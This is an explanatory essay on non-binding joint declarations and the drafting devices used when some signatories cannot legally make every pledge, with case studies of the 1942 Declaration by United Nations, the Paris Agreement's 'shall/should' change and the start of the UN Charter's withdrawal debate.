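# Non-binding joint declarations and the pledges some signatories cannot legally make

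## What a joint declaration is and why some signatories cannot promise everything in it

A joint declaration is a single text in which several governments or companies state common aims or promises. Governments have issued them on war aims, human rights, the removal of terrorist videos from the internet and, since 2023, the safety of artificial intelligence. Companies also sign them, either with governments or only with each other. Most joint declarations are not legally binding, but signatories usually expect one another to keep their word.

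The signatories rarely have the same powers. A prime minister with a solid parliamentary majority can usually deliver whatever a declaration calls for. An American president may first need the Senate's consent, or may run into a constitutional right that no branch of government can set aside. A company has to obey competition law even when a government supports what it is doing. These obstacles are legal limits, meaning rules of a signatory's own law, or facts about its status, that stop it from validly making or keeping a pledge. Drafters still want everyone to sign the same text, and since at least the Second World War they have relied on a fairly small set of techniques to achieve this.

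### Treaty or political commitment

A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law, whatever its title. A political commitment is a promise that the signatories mean to keep but that does not bind them in law. *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Schachter, 1977) sets out the general view that an agreement has no legal force unless the parties intend to create legal rights and obligations.

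A document's title does little to determine whether it is a treaty. In 1975 the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed the Maroua Declaration, which extended the maritime boundary between their countries. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that this declaration was a treaty. In May 2025 the same court held that the "Bata Convention", on which Gabon relied in a dispute with Equatorial Guinea over islands and borders, was not a treaty, despite its more formal name. Schachter cites a 1957 survey that found thirty-nine different names for treaties.

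A state that breaks a political commitment owes no reparation, and no court will order it to comply. Schachter notes that this does not follow from the definition. One could imagine a system in which a non-binding agreement worked like a contract that either side may end at will, so that a breach before the ending would still have legal consequences. But although states have made many of these agreements, he found no sign that anyone had treated non-performance as a ground for legal sanctions.

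He also thinks lawyers are too quick to dismiss commitments that are only political. Inside a government, such a commitment works as an instruction to officials to vote, spend or legislate accordingly. Between governments, it gives each signatory standing to complain about the others, even on subjects that used to be domestic matters. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger made a similar point to a Senate committee in 1975 about American undertakings on the Sinai. He said that although some of them were not binding, the United States was not morally or politically free to act as if they did not exist.

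A non-binding agreement can even have some legal effect. Suppose governments informally agree how to share out the seats of an international body, as they did in London in 1946 for the Security Council, and one of them later challenges an election that followed the plan. Schachter thought the body could reasonably refuse to hear the challenge because the other governments had relied on the agreement. Lawyers call this principle estoppel, and how far it applies to non-binding texts is still disputed.

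### How drafters signal what they intend

Whether a declaration is binding depends on what its signatories intended. Governments are often reluctant to write "this is not binding" into a text they want people to take seriously, so readers look for clues in the wording. Foreign ministries choose their wording consistently enough that the usual phrases can be set out side by side.

| Feature | Usual in a treaty | Usual in a political commitment |
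|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "shall", "agree", "undertake" | "will", "should", "intend to" |
| Name for those who join | "parties" | "participants" |
| Start | "enters into force" | "takes effect", or nothing |
| Final clauses | ratification, accession, withdrawal, disputes | few or none |
| Registration with the UN | yes | no, sometimes with a sentence to that effect |

British officials deliberately use "will" in documents they do not want to be treaties, but an ordinary reader may well take it as a firm promise. "Shall" is the conventional verb of obligation, though a drafter can weaken it by adding a soft object, as in "shall work towards", an example from Hollis (2020), *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements*. Hollis wrote his guidelines for the Organization of American States after foreign ministries' lawyers asked for help in 2016, and he drew on replies from thirteen governments. He warns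 that different states may apply different tests for what counts as a treaty. This matters for joint declarations because two signatories can leave the same ceremony with different ideas of what they have signed.

The final clauses of a treaty cover procedural matters, including whether, when and how a party may withdraw. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a default rule of international law applies. A political commitment does not need such a clause, because a signatory that withdraws breaks no legal duty.

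Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice. Leaving a text unregistered therefore suggests that its makers did not consider it a treaty.

But none of these clues is conclusive, and neither is publication in an official treaty collection, another sign that Schachter lists. The US State Department printed the 1945 Yalta agreement in its official series of executive agreements and still had it in the government's list of treaties in 1963, although it had told Japan in 1956 that the text was only a statement of common purposes with no legal effect in transferring territory. Schachter suspects the ambiguity was deliberate. Vague language can also mislead, since treaties of friendship or cultural cooperation can be very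 vague, yet the parties regard them as binding. Conversely, the "gentlemen's agreement" of 1908, under which Japan curbed the emigration of labourers and the United States refrained from discriminatory immigration laws, was quite specific but probably not binding. Both sides observed it for nearly two decades, until Congress passed the 1924 immigration act. Schachter advises treating vague language as a sign of non-binding intent only when the text and the circumstances leave the matter open.

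### The International Law Commission takes up the question

For a long time, nobody with official standing tried to turn these clues into a method. Münch (1969) complained in *Non-binding Agreements* that the debates of the International Law Commission, the expert body that helps the UN General Assembly develop and codify international law, had produced no criteria for telling a binding agreement from a non-binding one. The Commission added the topic to its programme in 2023 and put the French lawyer Mathias Forteau in charge of it.

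The International Law Commission's progress has been slow, partly because UN budget cuts shortened its 2025 session. Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) set out six draft conclusions, but the Commission's *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2025) records only one working-group meeting on the report, on 21 May 2025, two days after the judgment on the Bata Convention. The full debate took place a year later. On 5 June 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, which cover the same subjects as Forteau's six.

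The core of the adopted text is close to what Schachter wrote in 1977. Whether an agreement binds depends on the intention of the participants, and where they have not stated it expressly, one looks at a set of indicators as a whole, case by case. The hardest argument was over texts that contain an explicit "not legally binding" clause. Forteau had first proposed that an express indication by all the parties should be sufficient. The adopted wording is "normally sufficient" because, as drafting committee chair Fife explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026), the rest of the text might contradict the clause, for instance by providing for the settlement of disputes. Some members wanted the clause to create a presumption, while others objected that this would let drafters write binding terms and then disown them. The adopted text does not include a presumption.

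Fife noted that governments that join a text later may not share the intention of those who negotiated it, which bears directly on joint declarations. By his account, the committee also excluded private entities from its definition, which covers states, international organisations and, within a state, ministries, agencies, cities and provinces. A promise that AI companies make to a government therefore falls outside the project, even if it closely resembles a declaration among states.

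Some texts mix binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova, who attended the session as assistant to the Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that one commissioner raised the Yaoundé Code of Conduct, an anti-piracy text that is expressly non-binding except for a single provision. Forteau had argued in writing that one binding provision makes the whole text a treaty. After the debate, he agreed to address such cases in the commentary.

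The list of indicators, which most practitioners are waiting for, is due in 2027, as are draft conclusions on the legal effects of non-binding texts. In discussing those effects, members were wary of both estoppel and good faith. The Commission issued its 2026 report in September, and the legal committee of the General Assembly took it up from 26 October. Governments want the Commission's help but also distrust it. In the 2024 debate, by Forteau's count, nineteen states favoured draft conclusions as the form of the work. Israel wanted only a report, and Malaysia opposed even a list of model clauses, arguing that standard wording would reduce states' room for manoeuvre.

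### Four kinds of legal limit

Knowing that a text is non-binding does not explain why a particular signatory needed it to be. The reasons fall into four groups.

- Powers reserved to a legislature: a US president cannot ratify a treaty under Article II of the Constitution without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present.
- Constitutional rights: the First Amendment stops the US government from ordering a website to delete most extremist speech.
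- The signatory's status or capacity: a company cannot become a party to a treaty between states, and Colombia, as Hollis records, does not recognise agreements made by its ministries or provinces as binding under international law.
- Other law that binds the signatory: US antitrust law forbids rival companies to agree to restrict output, whatever their motive.

Lack of capacity mostly prevents a signatory from making a binding promise, while constitutional rights and antitrust law interfere with keeping one. A president who lacks a power that belongs to the legislature can at least ask the legislature to act, but removing a constitutional right requires amending the constitution.

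### Article 46, or why a government's own law is a poor excuse

A government that signs a binding treaty and later discovers a limit in its own law can almost never use that limit as a defence. Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The one narrow exception, in Article 46, concerns how the state gave its consent. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

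A state that relies on Article 46 has to show that it broke a rule of its own law about who has the power to conclude treaties, that the rule is of fundamental importance, and that the violation was manifest. A violation is manifest if it would have been objectively evident to any other state acting normally and in good faith.

The Maroua Declaration shows how hard it is for a state to escape an agreement by citing its own constitution. Nigeria argued that its constitution required the approval of the Supreme Military Council, which had never approved the text. The International Court of Justice accepted that rules about the authority to sign treaties are of fundamental importance. But it rejected Nigeria's argument and upheld the boundary, holding that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and that countries have no general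 duty to keep up with one another's constitutional developments.

Even the US Senate's role in approving treaties, probably the best-known rule of this kind, is a weak plea. Presidents routinely conclude executive agreements, which are international agreements made without the Senate's two-thirds consent. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) gives averages of about 257 executive agreements a year under Bill Clinton, compared with about 23 treaties a year sent to the Senate. A foreign minister would therefore see nothing unusual in an American signature on a document without a Senate vote.

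A state cannot use Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to escape a treaty that conflicts with constitutional rights, because the article covers only rules about who may conclude treaties. The US Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no agreement with a foreign nation can free the government from the restraints of the Constitution. The United States could therefore owe other countries a duty that its own courts forbid it to perform. States can avoid this conflict by making a reservation, a formal statement that excludes a provision of the treaty. The United States made one in 1992, when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but declined any duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects.

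A political commitment creates no legal duty, so a government that fails to keep it has no legal breach to excuse and no need to invoke Article 46. This is a large part of its appeal to governments unsure of what they can deliver.

A non-binding declaration works well for signatories that lack the power to make a binding promise, but it does not help those that lack the power to keep the promise. A government that is barred from censoring speech is still barred after it signs a non-binding text about online speech. Two companies that reach an informal understanding can still violate antitrust law, which does not require a formal contract. For those signatories, the drafters also have to change the wording.

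### The drafters' techniques

Six techniques recur, and drafters often combine them. Most involve some deliberate vagueness, so that signatories with different powers or aims can all accept the wording.

- A weaker verb. "Should" or "intends to" replaces "shall".
- A limited object. The signatory promises only the part it can deliver, such as publishing a plan, and leaves out the result.
- A saving clause. These are words that exempt existing laws or obligations from a pledge, such as "consistent with national law".
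- A separate statement. The common text stays as it is, and one government puts its own reading on record beside it.
- A lesser form of joining. A government or company "supports" or "endorses" a text that others sign, or joins by adherence, that is, after the first signatories have signed, and on terms of its own.
- Silence. The drafters leave the awkward subject out.

The best-documented case of the weaker verb is in a treaty, the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement is binding under international law, but its provisions differ in strength. Under Article 4(2), each party "shall" prepare and communicate a national climate plan. The object of this duty is limited, because parties are not also required to achieve what their plans promise.

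Article 4(4) of the Paris Agreement covers the kind of target countries set. The French hosts circulated the final draft on 12 December 2015, the last day of the conference. Under that draft, developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue enhancing their efforts. The American delegation noticed the "shall" and said it could not accept the agreement with that word there.

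The reason was that President Barack Obama intended to join the Paris Agreement by executive agreement, without a Senate vote. The legal case for doing so was that the Senate had already consented to the parent climate convention in 1992, and American law already allowed the government to regulate emissions. A new, legally binding emissions target would have gone beyond that existing authority. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the 1992 convention, it put on record that any later agreement on binding targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. Obama had no realistic prospect of winning the sixty-seven votes he would have needed there. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against the kind of climate deal that became the Kyoto Protocol, and in 2015 the Republican majority was hostile to Obama's climate policy as a whole.

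Reopening the text could have let every other delegation seek changes too, so the French presidency treated the verb as a mistake. After a delay, an official read out the change to "should" in a list of small technical corrections during the closing session, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later. The United States joined in September 2016 without a Senate vote.

One can argue about how much the change gave away. Since the agreement contains no duty to hit a target, a "shall" in Article 4(4) might have bound developed countries only to set targets of a certain type. That would have been a legal duty all the same, and it was enough to put the president's authority in doubt. The episode also shows the price of avoiding the legislature. The agreement has a withdrawal clause, and Donald Trump used it twice, so that the United States left in November 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden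 a few months later, and left again in January 2026. Congress voted on none of it. (Presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties on their own as well, so the executive agreement is at most part of the explanation.)

### Why drafters choose texts that do not bind

Legal limits are only one reason for choosing a non-binding text. Schachter gives the simplest explanation, that states may be able to reach a non-binding agreement when they cannot reach a treaty, and he thought it foolish to despise the agreement for that.

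Kal Raustiala, in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), adds that negotiators trade legal form against other things, including how far the agreement asks states to depart from what they would have done anyway and how closely anyone will check. Governments that insist on a binding text often accept weaker substance or weaker monitoring in return. A non-binding pledge can therefore be more demanding than a treaty on the same subject. If that is right, legal force alone is a poor basis for ranking agreements, though it is commonly used that way. One signatory's legal limits then affect the bargain for everyone, since accommodating its constitution may mean weaker commitments for all, or stronger commitments in a non-binding text.

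The most detailed evidence on how governments behave comes from Bradley and colleagues, and it concerns the United States. The country had no central collection of its non-binding agreements, so they built two databases, one of joint statements and communiqués and one of formal non-binding agreements. They sent freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies and sued three departments. They then coded and analysed more than three thousand agreements. They also interviewed officials, and surveyed experts and officials in more than a dozen other countries, many of which had seen a similar shift away from binding agreements.

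One explanation for US presidents' use of non-binding agreements is mostly about Congress. Treaties sent to the Senate fell from about twenty-three a year under Clinton to about twelve under George W. Bush and five under Obama, and Trump sent only five in total in his first three and a half years. Binding executive agreements declined too, and most scholars think a president acting alone can conclude them only on a limited range of subjects. The executive branch maintains that it can make non-binding agreements on practically anything, with no vote in Congress and, until recently, no duty to report them. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

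Schachter thinks the non-binding form makes cooperation possible where a treaty would fail. This less flattering account adds that it also lets a president escape a check that the Constitution deliberately imposes. Both can be true of the same document, and it is often hard to tell from the text which motive was stronger, because the wording that respects a legislature's power also avoids a vote. Schachter pointed out in 1977 that nothing in the Constitution prevented Congress from demanding reports on political commitments as well as binding ones. Congress first required reports on some political commitments in December 2022, and the requirement took effect in September 2023.

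## The Declaration by United Nations of 1942

On 1 January 1942, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Declaration by United Nations, which included a promise not to make peace with the enemy separately from his allies. Congress never voted on the text, and no duty to report it existed at the time. The declaration consists of a preamble, two numbered pledges and a short invitation to others to join. Twenty-six governments signed it within a day, less than four weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the Second World War. The organisation founded in 1945 took its name from the declaration.

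The signatories differed in legal status. Eight were governments in exile whose countries Germany or its allies occupied. Nine were republics of Central America and the Caribbean that had only just declared war and were unlikely to do much fighting. The Soviet Union was at war with Germany but at peace with Japan, and India was under British rule.

### Eighteen days of drafting

The earliest draft in the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers* dates from 14 December 1941. It called for the United States, Britain, China, the Netherlands and others to use their full resources against the Axis powers and make no separate peace with any of them. A draft of 19 December added the Soviet Union and was based on the Atlantic Charter, the statement of war aims that Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had issued in August. Time magazine credited the drafting to Assistant Secretary of State Adolf Berle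 and an assistant, Carlton Savage.

Churchill arrived in Washington on 22 December, and his War Cabinet sent its comments on Christmas Day. *Memorandum by Mr. Carlton Savage* (Savage, 1941) records that two days later officials added the invitation to other nations and a plan for a Supreme War Council. The council was soon dropped because Roosevelt preferred to cooperate region by region for the time being. The declaration therefore set up no institutions, which probably helped it gain approval so quickly.

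Roosevelt handed a copy to the Soviet ambassador, Maxim Litvinov, on the evening of 27 December, and Moscow's amendments came back on the 29th. According to the *Memorandum by Mr. Savage* of that day, the Soviet government had first planned to issue its own declaration because it thought other governments might already have the joint text for signature. Instead it got its changes into the common text. The British disliked some of them, but the State Department warned that if they pressed their objections, Litvinov might have to consult Moscow again.

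The four largest powers signed in Roosevelt's study on the evening of 1 January. Berle collected the other twenty-two signatures at the State Department the next day. By his account in *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Latin American envoys came together at 11:30, except for the Panamanian ambassador, who was ill and came later. The Canadian minister's only authority to sign was a telephone call, which Berle accepted at once. Everyone had signed by 2:05.

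Richard Casey, the Australian minister in Washington, had cabled the draft home on 28 December, so the Soviet changes are easy to trace. The left-hand wording below comes from his *Cablegram 1228* (Casey, 1941), and the right-hand wording from the official American print, *Declaration by United Nations* (U.S. Statutes at Large, 1942).

| Passage | Draft of 28 December | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
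| Where the signatories defend human rights | "not only in their own lands but everywhere" | "in their own lands as well as in other lands" |
| Duty to keep fighting | "to continue the war against" the common enemies | none |
| Enemies covered by the peace pledge | "the common enemies or any of them" | "the enemies" |
| What later members must be helping with | defeating members or adherents of the Tripartite Pact | "the struggle for victory over Hitlerism" |

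### "With which such government is at war"

In the first pledge, each government promises to employ its "full resources, military or economic" against the members of the Tripartite Pact, but only those "with which such government is at war". The pact was the 1940 alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan, which other states had since joined. A government with almost no army could read the word "or" as permission to contribute only economic resources, such as sugar or harbours.

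The Soviet Union could sign because the declaration pledged each government to fight only the Axis powers with which it was at war. It had concluded a neutrality pact with Japan in April 1941, was fighting for survival in the west, and did not want a second front in Siberia. It therefore promised to fight Germany and Germany's European allies but promised nothing about Japan. The Axis powers had made the same allowance in the Tripartite Pact, which the UK Foreign Office's *Joint Declaration by United Nations* (1942) prints alongside the declaration. One article of the pact preserves the existing relations of all three Axis powers with the Soviet Union.

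The phrase also protected Roosevelt, though this attracted less attention. Only Congress can declare war. It had done so against Japan, Germany and Italy in December, but did not declare war on Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, which had also joined the pact, until June 1942. An unqualified promise to fight every member of the pact would have committed the United States to three wars that Congress had not authorised. For the wars it had authorised, Congress had already pledged "all of the resources of the country" in the declarations of war, so the promise of full resources was hardly new.

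### No separate armistice or peace

In the second pledge each government promises to cooperate with the other signatories and not to make a separate armistice or peace "with the enemies". Unlike the first pledge, this one is not limited to enemies with which the government is at war. Moscow's redraft removed the duty to continue the war, which could have embarrassed a government not at war with Japan, and replaced "the common enemies or any of them" with the vaguer "the enemies".

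On 31 December the British government objected that the new wording could be read as a British and American promise not to make peace with Japan without Soviet consent, although the Soviet Union had not promised to treat Japan as an enemy. The signed text leaves this ambiguous. "The enemies" could mean each government's own enemies, which would give the Soviet Union no say over peace with Japan, or the enemies of any signatory, which would let it veto the end of a war it was not fighting.

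Casey also saw that, because the earlier draft barred signatories from making a separate peace, none of them could make peace until countries such as Haiti and Panama agreed. The Americans admitted this, but told him that the Central and South American republics would quite certainly follow the lead of the United States in such matters. That was a political prediction and did not address the wording of the draft. Casey's government did not press the point, and the small republics caused no trouble.

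The declaration has no withdrawal clause and names no date or event that would release its signatories. The Tripartite Pact, by contrast, was to run for ten years, with talks on renewal before it expired. The Allied drafters' choice is understandable, because a pledge not to make a separate peace is worth little if a government can withdraw just before making one. But it left unclear when the pledge would end, which later mattered because of the war with Japan.

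### The preamble: religious freedom and the Atlantic Charter

Roosevelt wanted a reference to religion because the Atlantic Charter had none, and many Americans had criticised the omission. No official record of his conversation with Litvinov survives. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on it relies partly on the diary of the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, who heard Roosevelt tell the story in Cabinet on 2 January. Roosevelt said that Litvinov had objected to "freedom of religion" but consented when the president changed it to "religious freedom".

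It is hard to find a legal difference between the two phrases. Roosevelt had argued to Litvinov that the American idea includes the right to have no religion, and the Soviet constitution of 1936 promised both freedom of worship and freedom of anti-religious propaganda, so a Soviet reader could take the second phrase in that sense. It also helped that the phrase appears in the preamble, among the things that victory would defend, and not in either pledge, so it did not commit any signatory to open churches.

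The preamble also records that all the signatories have subscribed to the principles of the Atlantic Charter, and in doing so they accepted its saving clause. In the fourth of the Charter's eight points, Roosevelt and Churchill undertook to further every state's access, on equal terms, to the world's trade and raw materials, but "with due respect for their existing obligations".

Britain needed the saving clause in the Atlantic Charter's fourth point, "with due respect for their existing obligations", because of the Ottawa agreements of 1932. Under these, Britain and the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Commonwealth, charged lower tariffs on each other's goods than on everyone else's. The American draft of the Charter called for access "without discrimination". Churchill could not accept that on his own authority, since the Dominions were parties to the agreements and made their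 own trade policy, and there was no time to consult them from a warship off Newfoundland. The final text dropped "without discrimination" and added the saving clause. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, had campaigned against imperial tariffs for years and was disappointed with reason, because the clause exempts the arrangements that the fourth point would otherwise have condemned.

Poland preferred making a separate statement to changing the text. When its ambassador signed, he drew attention to a declaration his government had made on 24 September 1941, at the London meeting where the Allies endorsed the Charter, and said he would put this in a note. Berle replied that the United States was glad to take note of it.

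### India without its government

India had signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 as a separate party, though Britain controlled its foreign policy. The War Cabinet at first wanted India left out of the declaration. A note to Churchill of 26 December 1941 called this a mistake, citing the Versailles precedent, and by 30 December the British government was asking for India to be included. The viceroy supported this, provided his council agreed.

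The Australian external affairs minister, H. V. Evatt, disagreed. In *Cablegram 1* (1942) he called the proposal "questionable" because India did not yet have the status of a self-governing nation. He also insisted that the Dominions sign separately and not appear as an inset group under Britain, as they had at Versailles. India signed anyway, but Evatt had identified a real problem. The signatories subscribed to the Atlantic Charter, which respects every people's right to choose its own form of government, yet Churchill had told the House of Commons in September 1941 that this point was about Nazi-occupied Europe and not the British Empire.

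Sir Girja Shankar Bajpai, India's representative in Washington, signed for "The Government of India". He later telephoned Berle to say that he had reread his instructions and should have signed only for "India". He authorised Berle to erase the other words, which Berle and Savage did.

Berle recorded no reason, but a likely one is that the Government of India did not govern the princely states, hundreds of territories inside India whose rulers had their own relations with the British Crown. London was worried about this during the same days and held that only the king could speak for the states. It wanted the declaration to be between "high contracting parties", the old treaty formula for heads of state, so that the king could issue the signing powers himself. Canada objected, and the final text uses "Governments" instead. Signing as plain "India" was then perhaps the nearest available way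 to cover the whole country without claiming that its government spoke for all of it.

### Bodies that were not governments

The Free French, General Charles de Gaulle's London-based movement, were the hardest case. They had fought Germany since 1940 and held several French colonies, but Washington recognised the Vichy regime as the government of France and wanted to protect its prestige. Casey reported that the Americans excluded the Free French because they were not a "Government" and because their signature would be a blow to Vichy. De Gaulle's forces had also just annoyed Hull by seizing the islands of St. Pierre and Miquelon, off Newfoundland, from Vichy on 24 December.

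British officials disliked the exclusion of the Free French. One pointed out that it was illogical to admit Central American countries that would probably never fight while turning away troops then fighting in Libya. London suggested adding "or authorities" after "nations" in the final paragraph, so that the Free French could at least join afterwards. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, noted that the word was still under discussion on 1 January, but it was not added.

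The solution was an explanation given outside the text. On the instructions of Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, Berle told each envoy who came to sign that the principal signatories understood the final paragraph to permit adherence by free representatives of conquered peoples that had no actual government. But such representatives "of course were not at war", Berle explained, so they could not enter into a covenant not to make a separate peace and would have to adhere to the "principles" of the declaration.

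Berle argued that war and peace are legal relations between states, that a body that is not a government cannot be in either, and that nobody can promise to abstain from an act not open to them. He applied the same reasoning to Denmark, whose minister in Washington had broken with his occupied government. The Norwegian minister objected to putting Denmark in the same category as Norway, which had chosen to fight. Berle replied that the text could not provide for a Danish signature because the Danish government was not at war.

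For the Free French, though, the argument depends entirely on recognition. They held ports and airfields in Africa and the Pacific and could have agreed a ceasefire with the Germans, which was the kind of armistice the pledge existed to prevent. They could not give the promise because the United States had decided not to treat them as a government.

A few days later the State Department announced that the United States, as depository of the declaration, was offering to let "appropriate authorities which are not Governments" adhere to its principles. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Way Opened* (1942) dates the statement 4 January, but the department's bulletin gives 5 January, according to the notes to *A Joint Declaration by the United States of America* (1942). The Associated Press took the offer as an unmistakable invitation to the Free French, and added that it also seemed to let in anti-Nazi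 organisations of Germans, Italians and Japanese.

De Gaulle did not want that. His representative in Washington, Adrien Tixier, told the State Department that the general could not adhere if this put his movement on the same footing as the Free Germans, the Free Austrians or the exiled King Carol of Romania, none of whom had troops in the war or controlled any territory. *Memorandum by Mr. Samuel Reber of the Division of European Affairs* records that the French accepted that Washington would not recognise them as a government. They asked for some acknowledgement that they held strategic territory, perhaps on the British model, which treated their committee as representing all Frenchmen who rallied to it.

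Other declarations of the time included the Free French without difficulty. When the occupied countries met in London on 13 January 1942 to condemn German atrocities, the Free French National Committee was listed among the signatories, between the governments of Czechoslovakia and Greece. The United States was not always strict about status either. In June 1942 it accepted the adherence of the Philippines, which was still under American sovereignty and did not become independent until 1946. France did not adhere until 26 December 1944, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Declaration by the United Nations* (1942), two months after the Allies had recognised de Gaulle's government.

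### The president and the Senate

Roosevelt could promise not to make a separate peace because he only had to refrain from submitting a treaty, and the Senate cannot consent to one that a president has not submitted. He could not promise that the United States would join a common peace, since a peace treaty needs the Senate's consent. Officials in Washington remembered that the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles and that Congress had then ended the war with Germany by its own resolution in 1921. The only promise about peace in the declaration is not to conclude one alone.

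The Constitution nearly exempted peace treaties from the two-thirds rule. McDougal and Lans (1945), in *Treaties and Congressional-Executive or Presidential Agreements*, recount that on 7 September 1787 the Constitutional Convention adopted James Madison's proposal to let a simple majority of the Senate approve treaties of peace. The next day it removed the exception by the same margin.

The president's power to make even this promise alone is debatable. Campbell's *United Nations Declaration* calls the declaration the first American military alliance since the one with France in 1778. Congress had ratified the French alliance. Roosevelt's best argument was that Congress had declared war and pledged the country's resources to winning it, and that agreeing with allies on how to fight is ordinary work for a commander in chief. This argument holds while the fighting lasts but weakens once the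 enemy has surrendered, because the pledge then only restricts peacemaking, a power the Constitution divides between the president and the Senate.

The Senate came closest to endorsing the pledge in a resolution on war aims, which it debated in the autumn of 1943. The committee's text, in Connally (1943), *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States*, called on the United States to cooperate with its "comrades-in-arms" in securing a just and honourable peace. It also called on the country to help set up an international authority to prevent aggression, but only "acting through its constitutional processes".

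### Was it a treaty?

According to Time, editorial writers were asking what the declaration meant within two weeks of its signing. Lawyers can still argue about its legal status. The Statutes at Large print it under the heading "International Agreements Other Than Treaties", but this doesn't mean it was non-binding. In American usage a "treaty" is an agreement that has gone to the Senate, and the heading also covers binding executive agreements. *The Names and Scope of Treaties* (1957) describes the declaration as both the alliance of the Second World War and, for the United States, "an executive agreement of the President".

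Britain went further by publishing the text in its Treaty Series and registering it with the League of Nations, whose Covenant required members to register their treaties and other international engagements. The British had expected from the start that the document might take full treaty form, so they argued over royal signing powers, and Australia had asked for a separate power from the king in case it did. Washington also called itself the "depository", the usual word for the government that keeps the original of a treaty.

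The evidence that the Declaration was not binding is thinner. The text has no provision for ratification or entry into force and no procedure for disputes. One signatory had received authorization only by telephone. Schachter's example of the Yalta agreement is a reason not to rely on where a government publishes a text as evidence that it is binding.

On balance, the two pledges, unlike the preamble, look binding. "Pledges itself" is a strong verb, and the promise not to make a separate peace is specific enough that anyone could tell if a government broke it. How governments behaved afterwards is also some evidence. When the pledge eventually became inconvenient, British officials concentrated on interpreting it, and none of the arguments they prepared was that it had no legal force.

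### The pledge after the war

No signatory made a separate peace while the fighting lasted, and the Allies concluded armistices without needing every signatory's consent. General Dwight Eisenhower presented the terms of the Italian armistice of September 1943 on the authority of the American and British governments and "in the interest of the United Nations", and Marshal Pietro Badoglio's Italian government accepted them. The armistices with Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary followed a similar pattern, with the Soviet Union as the third power. By March 1945 another twenty-one governments had adhered to the declaration, many of them in February, after the Allied leaders at Yalta made a declaration of war by 1 March a condition of invitation to the founding conference of the United Nations organisation.

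The problem London had foreseen arose over Japan. The Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan in August 1945, in its last week. By 1950 the United States wanted a peace treaty that would leave Japan free to rearm. The Soviet government opposed this, and in November it asked whether a separate peace would be contrary to the declaration. The United States replied on 27 December, in an aide-mémoire that *Far Eastern Commission* summarises, that no nation had a perpetual power to veto others' making peace.

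The British prepared their own answer in an annex on *Russian Participation* to a memorandum for the UK Cabinet, *Japanese Peace Treaty* (1951). They expected the Russians to accuse them of violating the pledge. They would reply that the Russians were responsible for their own absence, and that the pledge could not mean that a small minority, five signatories at most, might hold up a settlement nearly six years after the fighting had stopped. They also noted, for propaganda purposes, that Russia had not been at war with Japan when it signed, had entered the war at the last moment, and would look slightly ridiculous lecturing others about a separate peace.

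The stronger argument is that the pledge lapsed once the fighting ended. Such a pledge is meant to stop an ally from dropping out and leaving the others to fight on, and by 1951 nobody was fighting Japan. But the drafters set no time limit, so the British had to read one into the text. The propaganda point is weaker than it looks, because the signed text does not clearly limit the pledge to a government's own enemies, and the British government itself had complained about this in 1941.

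Moscow's longest complaint, the *Remarks of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republic's on the draft Japanese peace treaty* (1951), relies on the later Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam texts, which deal with Japan directly, and does not invoke the 1942 pledge. The communist government in Beijing did cite the declaration. Neither protest changed the outcome. On 8 September 1951 the United States, 47 other Allied powers and Japan signed the peace treaty in San Francisco without the Soviet Union or either Chinese government. The U.S. Senate finally voted the following March and approved the treaty by 66 to 10, according to another U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*.

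As Yosha Bunko's *Declarations and treaties* points out, Article 26 of the San Francisco peace treaty refers back to the 1942 declaration. For three years, Japan had to be ready to make peace on substantially the same terms with any state that had signed or adhered to the declaration, was at war with Japan and had not signed at San Francisco. The article thus entitled governments to a separate peace on the basis of a declaration in which they had promised not to make one. India, by then independent, and the Chinese government in Taiwan each concluded a peace treaty with Japan in 1952. The Soviet Union ended its state of war with Japan by a joint declaration in 1956, and Russia and Japan have never signed a peace treaty.

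## The United Nations Charter of 1945 and the missing withdrawal clause

Fifty governments signed the Charter of the United Nations in San Francisco on 26 June 1945. Unlike most joint declarations, the Charter is a binding treaty. It belongs here because its drafters deliberately left out a withdrawal clause, and the record of that decision is unusually full.

The Charter's opening words somewhat obscure that it is an agreement between governments. The first draft of the preamble began with "The High Contracting Parties", but the American delegation had this changed to "We the Peoples of the United Nations". According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, the delegates recognised that only governments could make such an agreement, so they ended the preamble with a sentence in which "our respective Governments" agree to the Charter. States that had attended the conference or signed the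 wartime declaration that gave the organisation its name could become founding members by ratifying the Charter.

### Two years' notice

The Covenant of the League of Nations, which came into force in 1920, had a withdrawal clause that let a member leave after two years' notice if it had by then fulfilled all its international obligations, including those under the Covenant. A member could also leave by rejecting an amendment to the Covenant, in which case it was not bound by the amendment but lost its membership.

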